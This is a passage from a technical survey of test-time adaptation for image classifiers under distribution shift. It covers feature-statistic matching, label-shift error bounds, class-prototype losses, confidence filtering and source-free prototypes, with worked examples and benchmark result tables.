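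Σ w_l ‖h_l(corrupted image, with modules) − h_l(clean image, frozen model)‖²

The sum is over layers l, with weights w_l. A similar term compares the class scores, and another penalizes changes the modules make to the features of clean images.

After deployment the modules stay fixed, and the method adjusts only one strength per module, 36 numbers in all for the main model. For each batch, it starts every strength at 1, adjusts the strengths to lower the entropy of the model's predictions, and then predicts. Entropy minimisation can still make the predictions on one batch worse, but resetting the strengths before the next batch keeps the error from accumulating.

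To test whether the correction transfers, Sabour and colleagues trained the modules on 14 corruption types and tested them on the fifteenth, holding out each type in turn. Average accuracy on CIFAR-100-C rose from 61.6% to 78.2%. PEA, which aligns feature statistics during use, reached 75.7%. But PEA did better on fog (82.1% against 75.2%) and reduced contrast (86.4% against 75.1%). A correction learned from other corruptions can fail on a new one, while PEA takes its statistics from the stream, which contains the new corruption.

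A version of Drift-TTA for developers without clean images learns from pairs of corrupted and more heavily corrupted images. Its accuracy averaged 74.9% but was only 45.3% on impulse noise, almost nine points below the unadapted model's. Sabour and colleagues also derive a bound on how far trajectories can stay from their targets. The bound grows as the new corruption becomes less like the ones in training, and they note that it doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy.

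### Why matching might lower the error

The usual theoretical argument for matching comes from Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. For a classifier working on given features, they proved that

target error ≤ source error + D + λ

D measures how different the two sets of features are. Any two classifiers of the kind in use disagree on some fraction of source features and some fraction of target features, and D is the largest gap between those fractions for any pair. The remaining term, λ, is the lowest total of source and target error that any single classifier of that kind can achieve, so it is small if one classifier can do well on both sets of features.

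In test-time adaptation, the source error is the frozen head's error on the original source features. Developers measured it before deployment, and it stays the same however much the rest of the network changes. This part of the argument holds for any method that does not update the head.

Matching is meant to reduce D, but D can be large even when the stored statistics match. In the two-channel example, one classifier could use the sign of the first channel and another the sign of the second. They would agree on every source image and disagree on every foggy one, so D would be 1, its maximum, even though every mean and variance matches. Comparing covariances would detect this shift but could miss others, since distributions with very different shapes can share both means and covariances.

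The argument also requires λ to stay small, but adaptation can raise λ by changing the features it depends on. In the previous section's example of swapped car and pedestrian features, D could be zero, but every head that was right about a source feature would be wrong about the same feature in the target stream, so λ would be 1. Computing λ requires target labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues more generally that removing whatever distinguishes two sets of images can introduce an error that no one can observe, so the success of matching depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

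Eastwood and colleagues explicitly limit their method to measurement shift, where the scene is the same and only the way of recording it has changed, as with a new hospital scanner or different lighting. In that case, the source features would still separate the classes if the network could recover them. They contrast this with two standard benchmarks. In Office-31, "desk chair" covers visibly different objects in the source and target images. In VisDA-C, the computer-generated source images show only two people, so a model can learn details of those two figures that real photographs of people don't share.

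Their condition may be stricter than necessary. On VisDA-C, Liu and colleagues cut the error rate from 58.7% to 39.6% by matching feature statistics alone. But training on the side task alone lowered it to 25.7%, which fits the view that a model facing such a shift must learn new features as well as restore old ones.

### When the mix of classes changes

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues raised a more specific objection in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). If the classes occur in different proportions in the source and target data, they proved, then making the features match puts a floor under the error:

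source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_labels − d_features)²

Here d is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between source and target, computed once for the class proportions and once for the features. The formula holds when the class proportions differ more than the features do. As the features get closer, d_features shrinks and the lower bound rises.

With two classes, counting leads to the same conclusion. Suppose half the source images and 90% of the target images are positive. If the features have the same distribution in both, the head must label the same share of images positive in both. A head that is nearly perfect on the source labels about half the images positive, so it wrongly labels about 40% of the target images negative. Counting therefore gives a lower bound of 40% on the sum of the source and target errors, much higher than the 7.3% from the general formula.

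Now suppose the feature is a single number. Negatives cluster around −1 and positives around +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the head calls everything above 0 positive. It misclassifies an image when the feature falls more than two standard deviations from its class centre, towards the other class, which happens 2.3% of the time. If the weather stays the same but the share of positives rises from 50% to 90%, the unadapted model's error rate is still 2.3%.

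The overall mean, however, has risen from 0 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. A loss that matches the mean to the source's therefore shifts every feature down by 0.8. Positives now centre on 0.2, only 0.4 standard deviations above the threshold, so the model misses 34.5% of them. Negatives centre on −1.8, and the model almost always classifies them correctly. The total error rate is 0.9 × 34.5%, or 31.0%.

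Matching the variance as well doesn't help. It stretches the features around 0, which leaves every feature on the same side of the threshold. Matching the whole distribution makes things worse, as the counting argument predicts. The table assumes that this kind of matching keeps the features in order:

| Share of positives | Error without adaptation | Error after matching the mean | Error after matching the whole distribution |
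|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 10.1% |
| 70% | 2.3% | 8.1% | 20.0% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 17.0% | 30.0% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 31.0% | 40.0% |

A small change in the class mix does little harm if the method matches only the mean of the source features. The harm grows quickly as the class mix changes more, and matching more detailed source statistics makes it worse. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, matching lowers D, the divergence between the source and target feature distributions, but raises λ, the lowest combined error a single classifier can achieve on both.

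*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls matching overall feature distributions "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ between source and target. It proposes matching the features within each class and letting the proportions vary. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* applies this approach during adaptation by matching Gaussian class clusters. Liu and colleagues' theory avoids the problem by assuming that class proportions are the same in training and in use.

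Despite this objection, matching can still be better than doing nothing. If fog also lowers every feature by 1.5 while 90% of the images are positive, the positives centre on −0.5 and the unadapted model's error rate is 75.7%. Matching the mean puts the positives at 0.2 however much fog lowers the features, which reduces the error rate to 31.0%. The right correction would reduce it to 2.3%. In this example, matching beats leaving the model alone whenever fog lowers the features by more than 0.8. Matching therefore does most harm in mild conditions with an unusual class mix, and a benchmark of severe corruptions could miss that harm entirely.

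The objection doesn't apply to Drift-TTA while its modules are training, because it compares each corrupted image with its own clean original. Both images in a pair have the same class, so the class proportions are the same for the clean and corrupted images. This requires paired images, which a camera in use can't supply.

### Statistics within each image

Wang, Chi and colleagues designed their method, DA-TTA, for class-correlated streams. They first tested whether normalising with batch statistics matches the features to the source, as it is supposed to. With a shuffled stream, the normalised features had variances close to the source's, and the error rate was 20%. With a class-correlated stream, the variances were far from the source's, and the error rate was 79%.

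DA-TTA computes its statistics within each image. A channel produces a value at every position in the image, forming a map. For channel j, let m_j be the mean over the positions in the map and v_j the variance over those positions. Developers average both over the source images before deployment. During use, the loss over C channels is

(1/C) Σ ( |m_j − m_j,source| + |v_j − v_j,source| )

The method applies this at many layers and changes only the normalisation layers' scales and shifts. It adds entropy minimisation for confident predictions.

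It also blends the stored source normalisation statistics with those of the first target batch before adaptation begins, then keeps using the result to normalise. This prevents a later batch full of cars from distorting the normalisation, as it would if each batch were normalised with its own statistics.

To see why statistics within an image might help, take a channel that averages +1 on images of cars and −1 on images of pedestrians, with a variance of 1 across the positions in each image. The variance of a whole batch combines the variance within images and the variance between them, so it is 1 + 1 = 2 for a balanced batch and 1 for a batch of cars. Batch normalisation would divide by a different number in each case. The variance within an image is 1 either way, so the class mix doesn't affect the variance part of DA-TTA's loss.

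The mean part of the loss, however, can correct a feature that needs no correction. In a batch of cars, for example, m_j averages 1 instead of 0, so the loss pushes it down. Two properties of the method limit the damage. Because the loss uses the absolute value of the gap, the push is equally strong whatever the gap's size, and an unusual batch doesn't cause an unusually large step. The target is also fixed, so a batch of cars and a later batch of pedestrians push the shift in opposite directions and their effects largely cancel out.

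Wang, Chi and colleagues tested DA-TTA on streams with strongly clustered classes, restarting for each corruption. On ImageNet-C they sorted the images by class. One of the competitors is LAME, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the predictions for each batch. Another is MEMO, which adapts to a single image by using altered copies of it. These are the average error rates, in percent:

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
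|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 46.5 | 82.0 |
| Batch statistics | 75.7 | 55.3 | 95.8 |
| Tent | 77.0 | 59.1 | 96.7 |
| Best competitor | 27.6 (RoTTA) | 39.3 (MEMO) | 70.7 (LAME) |
| DA-TTA without entropy minimisation | 28.1 | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| DA-TTA | 24.3 | 31.6 | 64.8 |

Matching without entropy minimisation cut the error rate on ImageNet-C by almost twelve points compared with the unadapted model, while using batch statistics raised it by nearly fourteen. But matching alone beat LAME by only 0.6 points, and on CIFAR-10-C it did slightly worse than RoTTA. Most of DA-TTA's lead over LAME comes from the added entropy loss. Tent, which combines entropy minimisation with batch statistics, collapses on the same stream, but entropy minimisation appears to become useful once matching keeps the feature statistics close to the source's.

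The results fit the idea that statistics within images soften the objection, and a comparison of layers gives some further support. Later layers carry more information about the class, so the objection should apply most strongly to them. Wang, Chi and colleagues got an error rate of 67.1% on ImageNet-C when they matched only the first half of the network, and 64.8% when they matched the later half as well. If removing class information from the later layers did serious harm, matching them as well should have raised the error.

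The experiments don't isolate the effect of using statistics within images. The ablations remove the entropy loss and each half of the matching but keep the blended normalisation, so some of the gain over batch statistics could come from that blend alone. Running the same loss with statistics from the whole batch would test this more directly.

The streams also differ from the case that Zhao and colleagues describe. Sorting ImageNet-C by class makes each batch extremely skewed, but every class is still as common as before over the whole stream, so the false pushes from one class can cancel those from the next. They would not cancel for a motorway camera that sees hardly any pedestrians for months. The unadapted model also gets 82% of the images wrong, so even badly distorted matching could improve on it, as it did in the fog calculation.

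ImageNet-R tests DA-TTA under a lasting change in the class mix, because it contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. DA-TTA still lowered the error rate from 63.8% to 58.5%, while using batch statistics raised it to 69.2%. But 200 varied classes may have much the same average feature statistics as all 1,000, so the features probably changed less than the number of missing classes suggests.

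For continual adaptation, Wang, Chi and colleagues added a detector for changes in corruption. A model that has adapted to one corruption applies the wrong scales and shifts to the next, which raises the matching loss. The detector compares the average loss over a short recent window with the average over a longer one. When the short average exceeds the long one by a set factor, the method restores the original scales and shifts and blends the normalisation statistics afresh with the current batch. On a class-sorted run of 750,000 images covering all 15 corruptions, DA-TTA had an error rate of 68.6%, compared with 70.7% for LAME and over 99% for Tent. Its error rate was 3.8 points lower when it was restarted at the known boundaries between corruptions. A sudden change in the class mix can also raise the loss and trigger a reset.

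Touko and colleagues provide evidence from a less artificial stream. People wearing their electrodes make gestures in no particular order, so a short recording contains an unbalanced sample of gestures. They fitted a mixture of Gaussian clusters to the source features, then added small modules and trained them to make recent target features resemble samples from that mixture. With a tenth of one gesture, less than a second of signal, this raised accuracy on the rest of the session by about 13 percentage points. Using batch statistics gave almost no gain from so little data and took 21 gestures to gain 12 points.

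The method helped even though, by the counting argument, matching a fragment of a single gesture to the features of all gestures should do harm. One reason may be that the shift between days is large, as in the fog calculation. Another may be that the small modules cannot fit the mixture closely enough to do the damage. However, the adaptation lowered accuracy on recordings from other sessions. When Touko and colleagues replayed stored source examples during adaptation, accuracy rose by 12 points on the current session, using 21 gestures, and by 3 points on the other sessions.

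## Pulling features towards class prototypes

Class-by-class matching avoids the label-shift problem, but it relies on the model's own predictions to choose each image's class. A wrong prediction pulls the image's features towards the wrong class.

Chung and colleagues, whose prototype loss appeared earlier, tested this approach in continual adaptation, both alone and added to four existing methods.

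### From a class average to a loss

Before deployment, Chung and colleagues run up to 100,000 labelled source images, or about 100 per class for ImageNet, through the source model and average the features of each class. The resulting 1,000 source prototypes contain about two million numbers and then stay fixed. Storing a full covariance matrix for every class would require about two billion more.

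After deployment, the method first filters each batch. It drops any image whose prediction has an entropy above 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes. Each remaining image gets a pseudo-label ŷ, and the source loss is the squared distance between its feature z and the source prototype P_ŷ of that class:

L_source = ‖z − P_ŷ‖²

In the toy model from the first section, this loss moves the shift b the right way, whereas entropy minimisation moved it the wrong way. The source prototypes are 2 for cars and −2 for pedestrians. In fog the six scores average 1.5, and the model labels four images as cars and two as pedestrians, with one pedestrian wrongly labelled as a car. The assigned prototypes therefore average (4 × 2 − 2 × 2)/6 = 0.67. The shift that minimises the loss is 0.67 − 1.5 = −0.83, which is enough to classify all six images correctly. With the corrected pseudo-labels, the assigned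 prototypes average 0 and the best shift becomes −1.5, which exactly cancels the effect of the fog.

A second loss uses prototypes that follow the target stream. Each moving prototype Q_c starts as the classifier head's weight vector for class c, scaled to length 1. Whenever a batch contains confident images with that pseudo-label, the prototype moves slightly towards their average feature:

Q_ŷ ← 0.996 Q_ŷ + 0.004 z/‖z‖

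After 173 such updates, the starting vector still accounts for half of the prototype. The loss treats the moving prototypes, rescaled to length 1, as if they were a classifier head:

L_moving = −log [ exp(z·Q_ŷ) / Σ exp(z·Q_c) ]

This loss pulls a feature towards the moving prototype of its predicted class and pushes it away from the other prototypes. The original head still makes the predictions. Chung and colleagues intend the loss to keep the model from overfitting to the latest images, while the source loss keeps it from moving too far from the source.

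The full objective is the host method's own loss plus 50 L_source plus 2 L_moving. L_source and L_moving are on different scales, so the ratio of their weights doesn't measure their relative importance.

### Gains and losses in the experiments

These are the average accuracies over the 15 corruptions and the clean images that follow them, in percent:

| Host method | ImageNet-C | With both losses | CIFAR-100-C | With both losses |
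|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 32.56 | 44.23 | 67.61 | 68.82 |
| EATA | 49.81 | 51.32 | 68.06 | 69.53 |
| CoTTA | 37.42 | 46.91 | 66.65 | 68.09 |
| RMT | 41.68 | 42.78 | 72.18 | 72.79 |
| None (unadapted) | 21.65 | 45.96 | 55.14 | 68.59 |

Tent gains most from the prototype losses, and its gain on ImageNet-C grows along the stream, from 6 points on the first corruption to 24 on the twelfth. The early gain shows that the losses help the model adapt, and the growth suggests that they also prevent drift. Chung and colleagues' test with shuffled corruptions supports this reading, since Tent's average fell to 14.5% without the losses but was 44.6% with them.

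EATA already skips uncertain images and penalises changes to important weights, which leaves less drift to prevent. Its accuracy rose in all 16 conditions, but only by 1.5 points on average. The source loss alone raised it from 49.81% to 50.80%, and the moving-prototype loss alone to 50.56%. Chung and colleagues give this breakdown only for EATA, so it isn't clear which loss is responsible for the much larger gain with Tent. Part of the gain with CoTTA comes from using its student's predictions instead of its teacher's, which CoTTA normally uses. With the teacher's predictions, the combination reaches 43.84% instead of 46.91%.

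RMT is the least favourable case. Its average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by about a point, but its accuracy fell from 49.35% to 46.31% on fog and from 66.63% to 65.14% on clean images. RMT already pulls features towards source prototypes and replays source images, so it had less to gain. It also needed very different settings, with a source weight of 0.01 instead of 50 and a moving-prototype weight of 0.5 instead of 2. Because the source weight was 5,000 times smaller, the moving-prototype loss is the more likely cause of the drop on fog, though no experiment separates the effects of the two losses.

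With EATA, the source weight seems to matter little. Accuracy rises slowly up to a weight of 50 and hardly changes beyond it. EATA's own safeguards may explain this, because the prototype losses are more sensitive to the source weight when they run alone. Their accuracy on ImageNet-C then peaks at 45.96% with a source weight of 20, is still 45.29% at 50, and falls to 41.01% at 70. The weight of the moving-prototype loss matters even more, and raising it from 2 to 5 cuts accuracy from 45.96% to 26.55%. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that both weights need tuning for each host method, and say that good source weights typically lie between 20 and 50. The source weight used with RMT is far outside that range, and an operator with an unlabelled stream couldn't search for it by measuring accuracy.

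The prototype losses also make EATA less overconfident. On its own, EATA gives a quarter of its ImageNet-C predictions a confidence above 95%, and it predicts some classes far more often than they occur. Adding the losses improves its calibration, so its confidence matches its accuracy more closely, and spreads its predictions more evenly over the classes. Average entropy rises along with accuracy, so an operator who chose the version with lower entropy would get the less accurate one.

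Chung and colleagues also used the true labels to compute the class means of the target features. In every condition, these means were closer to the source prototypes with the losses than without them. This is better evidence than a low training loss, which measures only the distance to the prototype of the predicted class. The classes also moved closer together, but the spread within classes shrank by a larger factor, so the separation between them improved.

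### Clusters, soft assignments and contrastive losses

The squared distance has an odd property. It reaches zero only if every car has exactly the same feature, although cars differed from one another in the source data too. TTAC, the method in *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, avoids this by matching whole clusters. It models each class as a Gaussian and minimises

Σ KL( N(μ_c, Σ_c) ‖ N(μ̂_c, Σ̂_c) )

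where N(μ_c, Σ_c) is the stored source cluster for class c, and N(μ̂_c, Σ̂_c) is the target cluster built from images with that pseudo-label. The loss is zero when both the centre and the spread agree. Since a batch holds few images of each class, TTAC keeps running estimates of the target clusters.

Chung and colleagues added TTAC to EATA for comparison. On ImageNet-C it raised accuracy from 49.81% to 51.05%, almost as much as their own losses did. On CIFAR-100-C it lowered accuracy from 68.06% to 67.09%, helping by 1.6 to 3.1 points on the first three corruptions but hurting on all 13 remaining conditions, including clean images. The running estimates may carry features from earlier corruptions into later ones, or TTAC may suit noise better, since the first three corruptions are the three kinds of noise. To save memory, Chung and colleagues also left out TTAC's queue of recent images, which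 lowered the error rate from 11.9% to 10.9% in TTAC's own tests on CIFAR-10-C. A 2023 extension of *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* combines the cluster matching with self-training on strongly altered copies of each image.

A different way to soften the loss is to avoid committing to one class. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Test-Time Adaptation via Shift-agnostic Weight Regularization and Nearest Source Prototypes*, turn the similarities between a feature and all the source prototypes into probabilities:

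p(c) = exp(s_c / 0.1) / Σ exp(s_k / 0.1)

Here s_c is the cosine similarity between the feature and the prototype of class c, which depends on the angle between them and not on their lengths. The method minimises the entropy of these probabilities, which pulls the feature towards its nearest prototype. It also encourages the average prediction of each batch to spread across classes.

If an image has a similarity of 0.6 to the car prototype and 0.5 to the pedestrian prototype, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. An exact tie produces no pull, whereas the squared-distance loss would pull at full strength towards whichever class was chosen. This protection applies only near a tie, because with two classes, a 73% assignment already produces almost 90% of this loss's maximum pull.

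Adding the prototype loss lowered the error rate on CIFAR-100-C from 39.44% to 37.55%. The gain depends heavily on how the developers prepare the prototypes. Before deployment, Choi and colleagues train a small projection network on source images and distorted copies of them, so that both land near the same prototype. With their weight regulariser on, the error rate was 37.76% without prototypes and 35.65% with them. Training the projection without distorted copies raised the error rate to 37.88%, which removed the benefit of the prototypes. Comparing the original features with the prototypes, without a projection, gave 36.34%.

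RMT and SATA use prototypes in a contrastive loss, which compares similarities instead of penalising a distance. In RMT, Döbler, Marsden and Yang (2022), in *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation*, form a group of three vectors for each test image: its feature, the feature of an altered copy, and the nearest source prototype by cosine similarity. For two vectors i and v from the same group, the loss is

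−log [ exp(sim(i, v)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(i, a)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity after a further projection, τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similarities, and the sum runs over every other vector a in the batch. The loss falls when an image's feature is more similar to its own prototype and altered copy than to everything else.

"Everything else" includes other images of the same class. In a batch containing only cars, this formula would push each car away from the other cars and from their copies of the car prototype. RMT may therefore be a poor fit for class-correlated streams, although a shuffled batch drawn from 1,000 classes rarely contains enough images of one class for this to matter.

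*SATA* (Chakrabarty, Sreenivas and Biswas, 2023) uses the same groups of three and adds a loss that keeps predictions close to the source model's. Removing the prototypes raised the error rate from 16.1% to 16.2% on CIFAR-10-C, from 30.0% to 31.4% on CIFAR-100-C and from 60.2% to 61.1% on ImageNet-C. Most of SATA's improvement comes from the prediction loss, which by itself lowers the error rate on ImageNet-C to 61.3%, from 68.6% with batch statistics. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the prototypes add little because the prediction loss already rises when features leave the source's regions. With batches of eight images, adding the contrastive loss raised the error rate on ImageNet-C from 76.8% to 78.5%.

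Adding source prototypes improved EATA and SATA by only about a point each on ImageNet-C, but both already had another way of staying close to the source. A method that has no other way, such as Tent, can gain much more.

### Fixed or moving prototypes

Later papers differ on whether to keep prototypes fixed at their source values. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) still uses fixed source means as reference points. *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that fixed prototypes gradually stop matching the model's features as it adapts. Its method stores synthetic images and runs them through the current model to compute new prototypes.

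Other methods use target data to update the prototypes. *BP-TTA* (2026) uses only images with confident predictions. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) replaces each prototype with the average feature of the images assigned to it, to keep target features from drifting away from the prototypes. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) updates the model and the prototypes together.

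Whether to move the prototypes during adaptation depends on whether the classifier head also changes. If the head is frozen, its decision regions stay where the source features were, so a gap between the current features and the fixed prototypes is the error that the source loss is meant to correct. If the head changes too, a fixed prototype may no longer lie in the region the head assigns to that class.

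A moving prototype can follow such changes, but the model's labelling mistakes also move it. If the model labels enough trucks as cars, the car prototype moves towards the trucks, and the loss pulls cars that way too. Chung and colleagues found that their moving prototypes worked best when they moved slowly. Even the fastest setting they tried beat EATA alone, but they used it alongside the fixed source prototypes, which would have limited the effect of wrong labels.

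### When the pseudo-label is wrong

Fixing the prototypes doesn't help an image that the loss pulls towards the wrong one. Suppose the positive prototype is at +1 and the negative one at −1, and the head classifies any feature above 0 as positive. Fog has made a group of positive images so hard to tell apart that adaptation can only move them together. A share q of them has the right pseudo-label. If the group's average feature is z, the average squared-distance loss is, apart from a constant,

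q(z − 1)² + (1 − q)(z + 1)²

The loss is lowest at z = 2q − 1. With q = 0.8, it pulls the group to 0.6, which is short of the correct prototype but on the correct side of the threshold. With q = 0.5, the group ends up on the threshold, and with q = 0.4, it ends up at −0.2, on the wrong side.

The pseudo-labels change as the features move, which increases the difference. Suppose the features in the group are normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5. If 80% of them start above 0, the first pull moves the average to 0.6. That puts 88% above 0, so the next pull moves the average to 0.77. It settles at about 0.94, with 97% of the images classified correctly. If only 40% start above 0, the average moves the other way and settles at about −0.94, with 3% classified correctly. The fixed prototypes keep the features within the range of source features in both cases,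 so the feature distance looks equally good.

Pulling features towards the right class prototypes is harder than matching the shape of the source distribution. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* notes that two mixtures of clusters can match well even if some target clusters lie on the wrong source clusters. TTAC therefore pairs the clusters by class, but it takes the classes from pseudo-labels, so the pairing can still be wrong.

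When there are many classes, a group of images from one class can end up nearest to the correct prototype even if the model mislabels most of them. The loss pulls the group to the average of the assigned prototypes, weighted by how often the model assigns each. If the prototypes are equally long and equally far apart, this average is nearest to the prototype of the most frequently assigned class. Suppose the model labels 30% of a group of car images as cars and spreads the rest evenly over 70 other classes. The group still ends up nearest to the car prototype. But if the errors are concentrated on one class, so that the model labels 30% as cars and 40% as trucks, the group ends up nearest to the truck prototype.

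This would explain how prototype losses can work on ImageNet-C when most pseudo-labels are wrong. Under Gaussian noise, the first corruption in the stream, Chakrabarty and colleagues measured 15% accuracy for a model that only replaces its batch statistics. A model adapted with only Chung and colleagues' losses averaged 32.9% on the same corruption.

Real errors aren't scattered evenly, however. In *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) used true labels to find misclassified images from ImageNet-C. They compared the direction of each image's feature with those of the head's weight vectors, which training brings close to the class means. The features of misclassified images were much closer to the wrong class's vector than to the right one's, and the difference grew as the corruption became more severe. A prototype loss is therefore most likely to pull features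 the wrong way for the images that most need correcting.

The average error rate can also fall while one class gets much worse. In a test where the model was trained on computer-generated images and adapted to real photographs, TTAC lowered the error rate averaged over 12 classes from 65.2% to 36.7%. But its error rate on cars rose from 30.6% to 63.1%, while on trucks, which the source model almost never recognised, it fell from 99.5% to 67.8%. Replacing batch statistics alone raised the error rate on cars to 55.3%, so cluster matching can't be the whole cause.

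### What confidence filtering can fix

The usual way to handle wrong pseudo-labels is to use only confident predictions. This raises the share of correct labels when most are already right, but lowers it when most are wrong. In the example with prototypes at −1 and +1, a filter could keep only features more than 0.5 from the threshold. In the group that starts with 80% of its pseudo-labels right, 93% of the images that pass the filter have the right label, compared with only 32% in the group that starts with 40% right. The fog has moved most of the second group to the wrong side of the threshold, so the features furthest from it mostly have the wrong label.

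The experiments are also mixed:

| Method and benchmark | Measure | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTAC's cluster matching, CIFAR-10-C | Error | 14.32% | 11.33% |
| EATA with both prototype losses, ImageNet-C | Accuracy | 51.11% | 51.32% |
| Chen and colleagues' alignment loss, ImageNet-C | Accuracy | 53.17% | 51.39% |
| The same loss with entropy minimisation, ImageNet-C | Accuracy | 54.84% | 57.34% |

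TTAC benefits most, and it has the strictest filter of the three methods. It keeps an image only if the predicted probability, averaged over repeated passes, is high and has changed little between passes. The ablation also shows how much wrong pseudo-labels hurt accuracy. Without the filter, class-by-class matching had a higher error rate than matching all the features together by KL divergence, which needs no pseudo-labels and gave 11.72%. Adding the filter brought the error of class-by-class matching slightly below 11.72%, and using both kinds of matching gave 10.94%.

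Chung and colleagues take the small effect of their filter as a sign that the losses are robust to unreliable images. The filter may also have little effect because it is loose. For 1,000 classes, the entropy limit is 0.4 ln 1000 = 2.76. A prediction split evenly among 15 classes has an entropy of ln 15 = 2.71, so it passes, and the loss then pulls the feature towards one of the 15. *SloMo-Fast* rejects such predictions by also requiring a clear margin between the two most probable classes, but a margin rule can't detect an image that the model confidently misclassifies.

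With Chen and colleagues' loss, the same filter lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C when the loss was used alone, but raised it when the loss was combined with entropy minimisation. On CIFAR-10-C, the filter lowered accuracy slightly in both cases. Filtering always discards some training images, and these are the hard ones. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that this may throw away valuable information and that the remaining pseudo-labels can still be wrong.

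Some recent methods therefore keep uncertain images but treat them differently. Chen and colleagues combine the predicted probabilities with a score for how close the feature lies to each class's weight vector. Their loss pulls the feature towards the few classes with the highest combined scores. If the right class is among them, part of the pull is in the right direction even when the top prediction is wrong. On ImageNet-C's reduced-contrast images, this worked better than the plain pseudo-label once they had tuned the number of classes and the balance between the two scores.

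*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) addresses errors that accumulate in a few classes. It treats a shrinking range of predicted classes as a warning of instability, and points out that selecting reliable images alone doesn't keep the classes in balance. The method stores recent predictions and adjusts them until the class proportions match a target. This could prevent 40% of the cars from being labelled as trucks, but someone has to choose the target proportions. If the roadside camera records only cars for ten minutes, a balanced target would force wrong labels onto correctly classified images.

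A method can also restrain the features without assigning each image to a source prototype. *SaTeen* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) fits a low-dimensional subspace to the features of reliable target images and pulls all images towards it, including the uncertain ones. With separate adaptation to each ImageNet-C corruption, this raised average accuracy from 47.1% to 49.9%. *Maintaining Consistent Inter-Class Topology in Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Ni, Lyu et al.) instead keeps the centres of the target classes spread apart, so that they can't merge as they do in a collapse. Neither loss depends on which class is which, so neither would correct a model that had swapped the features of cars and pedestrians.

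## Building source references without the source data

Most of the feature alignment losses described so far require running source images through the model before deployment. The developers who trained the model can do this easily, but many operators download only its weights. Privacy rules, licences, cost or the size of the dataset may prevent them from getting the training images. Some training sets were never public, such as the 400 million captioned images OpenAI used to train CLIP, a widely used vision-language model.

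Developers who have the source data but can't ship it can compress the data, while an operator who never had the data has to build a reference from the model itself.

### The classifier's weights as prototypes

A linear classifier head already contains one vector per class. It scores a feature z for class c as

score_c = w_c · z + b_c

where w_c is the row of weights for class c and b_c is a constant. Training raises the car score on images of cars, which turns their features and the car row towards each other. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* therefore uses the rows as its starting prototypes.

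The paper that introduced DMSE tested replacing prototypes averaged from source images with classifier rows in three methods on ImageNet-C, using 5,000 images per corruption. RMT had an error rate of 60.2% with the averaged prototypes and 59.8% with the classifier rows. In the same order, the error rates were 60.1% and 60.5% for SANTA, a later version of SATA, and 58.0% and 58.1% for DMSE.

These differences are smaller than the variation between runs that should be identical. DMSE uses its prototypes in a contrastive loss with a temperature τ, which can't affect the results when the loss has a weight of zero. Yet with the weight at zero, three values of τ gave error rates of 61.0%, 59.3% and 59.6%. The rows therefore do about as well as source means in these methods, but perhaps partly because the methods don't depend much on where the prototypes lie, as SATA's small drop in performance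 without any prototypes suggested.

The paper also compares the rows directly with the true class means in a two-dimensional t-SNE plot for CIFAR-10. Both fall into the same ten groups. This is an easy test with only ten classes, and t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves distances.

The rows can also point in misleading directions. In the ResNet-50 that Hwang and colleagues use, a component common to all 1,000 rows makes up 81% of a row's length. It adds the same amount to every class score, so it never affects a prediction. Suppose the car row is (10, 1) and the pedestrian row is (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, and a loss that turns car features towards (10, 1) mostly changes the first entry, which has no effect on the choice between the two classes. Subtracting the average row leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which contain only the difference between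 the classes.

### Distilled and stored images

Replay needs images, and classifier rows, like class means, can't replace them. Dataset distillation compresses the source data into a small synthetic set, and *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation* describes a common way to do it. An inner loop trains a copy of the model on the synthetic images. An outer loop measures the copy's error on real source images and adjusts the synthetic pixels to reduce it. This needs the source data once, before deployment. The paper also includes optional penalties for synthetic images that look too much like the originals, so distillation alone may not guarantee privacy.

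Jang and colleagues, whose replay method appeared earlier, pair each target image with the distilled image whose feature is most similar. They added this to three existing methods on ImageNet-C, mostly with ten distilled images per class. These are the error rates, in percent:

| Host method | Alone | Nearest image | Random image | Farthest image | Nearest, one image per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
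| EATA | 58.0 | 56.6 | 57.3 | 58.7 | 57.8 |
| RMT | 59.8 | 57.4 | 60.2 | 61.9 | 57.9 |
| ROID | 54.5 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 53.7 |

RMT gains the most, even though it already uses source prototypes. Its gain depends on the pairing, since random distilled images made it slightly worse. Only about half of ROID's improvement comes from the losses on distilled images, and the rest comes from blending the weights back towards the source. On the hard version of CCC, the full method raised ROID's accuracy from 13.2% to 15.5%, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the standard deviations are 2.5 and 1.5 points.

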